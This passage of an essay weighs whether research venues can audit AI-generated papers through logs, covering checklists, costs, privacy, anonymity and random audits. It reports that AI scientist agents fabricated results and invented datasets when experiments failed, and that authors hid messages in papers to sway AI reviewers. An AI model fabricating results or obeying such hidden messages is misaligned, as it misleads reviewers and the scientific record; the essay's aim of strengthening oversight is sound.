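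Agents4Science, an October 2025 conference for research led by AI, asked for more. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that authors had to complete two checklists. One covered methods and ethics, and in the other they estimated how much of the work AI had done at each of four stages, from forming the hypothesis to writing the paper. The organisers rejected 62 of 315 submissions as incomplete. An AI agent also audited submitted code, and Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions* has a column for the results.

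Bianchi and colleagues recommend a similar checklist to journals but don't mention requiring logs. A checklist isn't enough. They report that an automated search flagged at least one possibly invented reference in about 56% of the complete submissions, all of which included both checklists.

The STAI-X conference came closer to a mandatory audit because it held back papers until the authors resolved the code problems reviewers raised.

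### The developers' answer

Nihar Shah presented the findings on the two AI scientist systems in May 2026 at the World Conferences on Research Integrity in Vancouver. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* reports what two of the systems' developers told the journal *Science* in response. Samuel Schmidgall, who helped develop Agent Laboratory, said the findings were worth taking seriously and that current systems come with many disclaimers about the need for human oversight at every stage. Jeff Clune, who helped build The AI Scientist, said his team was not advocating that people simply publish what these systems produce.

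This is a fair reply to anyone who takes the experiments as a measure of what careful scientists would publish, because Agent Laboratory lets users give feedback at any stage and the experiments were about fully automated research. But a disclaimer doesn't make anyone check, and NDTV notes that researchers under pressure to publish may not follow every step an agent takes. The problems would also have been hard to notice. Library Learning Space (2026), reproducing the start of the report in *Science*, describes them as subtle enough to need "a lot of sleuthing".

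A scientist supervising an AI agent needs much the same record as an outside auditor, so oversight does not really replace logs. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that scientists must oversee these agents, disclose what the agents contributed and answer questions about the work. An author who kept no logs will find it hard to answer a question about missing runs.

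### How much work would it take?

Zhou and Yu argue that careful record-keeping spread slowly in the past because individual researchers had to do the extra work without pay or credit. Software that drafts a paper can also maintain the record, link claims to evidence and stop when a check fails. They argue that record-keeping then takes little effort, but they have not measured this.

*A practical risk framework for large language model use*, which is about the life sciences, argues instead that logging every interaction is "neither practical nor necessary". It asks researchers to record which models they used, for what purposes, how they verified the output and what human judgment they applied. It also asks them to publish exact prompts if readers can't evaluate the work without them. The objection to full logging is much stronger for a biologist who consults several chatbots over a year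 than for an AI scientist system, which creates most of the record as it works.

Storage is a minor problem for logs. If each of the 23,918 submissions to ICML 2026 had included 100 megabytes of files, the total would have been about 2.4 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. Trained models are much larger. A model with a billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two gigabytes, so a venue might have to leave models with the authors.

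Reading the logs takes longer than storing them, but a language model can do much of it. In *Into the Unknown*, agents took 1,943 hours to produce 135 submissions, and grading them added about 63 hours (3%), or 28 minutes each. At the same rate, auditing every ICML submission would take about 11,200 hours, or less than five days with 100 audits running at once. SAI's median estimate of $8,900 per paper suggests that rerunning the experiments would cost far more.

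People would still have to check the findings. If one paper in ten had a particular fault, an auditor with the error rates from 2025 would flag about 8,300 of the ICML papers for it, most of them wrongly. At an hour per flag, checking them would take 8,300 hours of expert time for that fault alone. A better auditor would raise fewer flags, but reviewers aren't currently required to open the supplementary files, and they are unlikely to volunteer to check the flags that remain.

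The burden would also fall unevenly on authors. The World Conferences on Research Integrity (WCRI, 2026) discussion paper on a global standard for AI disclosure calls for proportionate rules that are no harder to follow in regions with fewer resources. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (2026) describes the three rounds of consultation behind it, which the Committee on Publication Ethics and an international association of publishers support. Requiring logs raises the same concern, because a well-funded laboratory probably has tracking software already, while a student working alone may have to set it up and learn it first. If a venue also expected authors to pay for reruns, some could not afford to submit.

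### Private data and anonymous review

A raw log can contain patients' records, passwords, unpublished ideas or a company's prompts. Some conferences' rules would also make it hard for reviewers to examine logs with AI. NeurIPS forbids reviewers to give submitted code to language models it hasn't approved. ICML's *LLM Policy* bars reviewers from asking a model about a paper's strengths and weaknesses. The policy counts a tool as privacy-compliant only if the tool doesn't use logged data for training and limits how long it keeps that data. A conference that wanted automated audits would have to approve an auditing tool or run one itself.

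Logs also make anonymous review harder. ICLR rejects a paper without review if anything in the supplementary files identifies the authors, and a log may contain a username in every file path. Removing the names changes the file, so its checksum no longer matches the original's. The venue could keep the original for a confidential auditor and give reviewers a cleaned copy.

An auditor that reads logs can also be manipulated. Luo and colleagues point out that researchers have hidden messages in papers to win favourable reviews from AI reviewers. Agents4Science scanned its submissions for such messages and found two. Logs can be far longer than papers, which leaves more room to hide them.

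### Would authors hand over honest logs?

Requiring logs only for AI-generated papers would depend on identifying those papers. Luo and colleagues warn that unscrupulous researchers may flood conferences with such papers under their own names, and those researchers won't volunteer the logs. NeurIPS (2026) ran Pangram, a program that recognises AI-written text, on submissions to its position paper track and found the share of AI-generated papers surprisingly high. But a text detector can't show whether an agent ran the experiments, and someone can write up an agent's results by hand. Requiring logs for all experimental papers would remove the reason to hide the use of an agent, but teams that don't use one would also have to provide logs.

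The Scholarly Kitchen's *Back to Basics* (2026) argues that vague and burdensome disclosure rules, together with fear, have led researchers to hide their use of AI, and that publishers should focus on accountability instead of more detailed reporting. The article is about statements on AI use, but it calls for protecting replication and reproducibility, which code and logs directly support. Still, fear could also make researchers withhold logs.

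Research teams have some reason to be afraid of sharing their logs. NDTV reports that Shah said the agents fabricated results when experiments went badly, but the paper doesn't say that bad results prompted the invented datasets. A team whose log contained something similar might not expect others to read it carefully.

Judging logs also gives authors a reason to log less. Two teams might each try 20 settings and publish the best. One submits all 20 runs, while the other, which did its early trials on a laptop, submits only one. If reviewers mark down the first team, other authors will learn to keep their trials out of the log. NeurIPS already asks reviewers to reward authors for being open about limitations, and a venue could apply the same principle to failed runs. It could accept any number of runs without penalty, as long as the paper reports how many there were and how the authors chose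 among them.

### Random, confidential and early audits

A venue could require all authors to keep their logs and code but inspect only a random sample. At the submission deadline, authors would upload just a checksum of their archive. If the venue chose their paper for inspection, they would hand over the files, and the venue would use the checksum to test whether the files had changed since the deadline. This would spare the venue most of the storage and expose fewer private files.

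Auditing a random 5% of the ICML submissions would cover about 1,200 papers, take 560 hours of machine time and, under the same assumptions as before, produce about 420 flags for people to check. A researcher with 15 submissions over several years would have a 54% chance of at least one audit. If all 15 had the same fault and each audit caught it 78% of the time, the chance of discovering it at least once would be about 45%. Random audits would be a weaker deterrent for someone who submits once, and they would fail if the runs that reveal the fault were never archived.

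Confidential review would help authors who have something legitimate to protect. ICLR already lets authors post a link to their code that only their paper's reviewers and area chairs can see. A venue could handle logs the same way, or have its own auditor read them and pass on only the findings and the log lines that support them. Other scientists would then have to trust an audit they couldn't repeat, so the venue should at least publish what its auditor checked and which files were missing.

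Authors can also audit their own work before submitting it. Bianchi and colleagues suggest using AI reviewers for this, because such reviewers catch some technical errors. An early audit takes none of the reviewers' time at the venue, lets private data stay with the team, and gives a student the chance to fix a faulty data split before making claims in the paper. But a team could change its paper and repeat the audit until the paper passed, which would be another form of post-hoc selection. A venue that accepted such audits could ask for the first report along with the last, and use a different auditor for its own checks.
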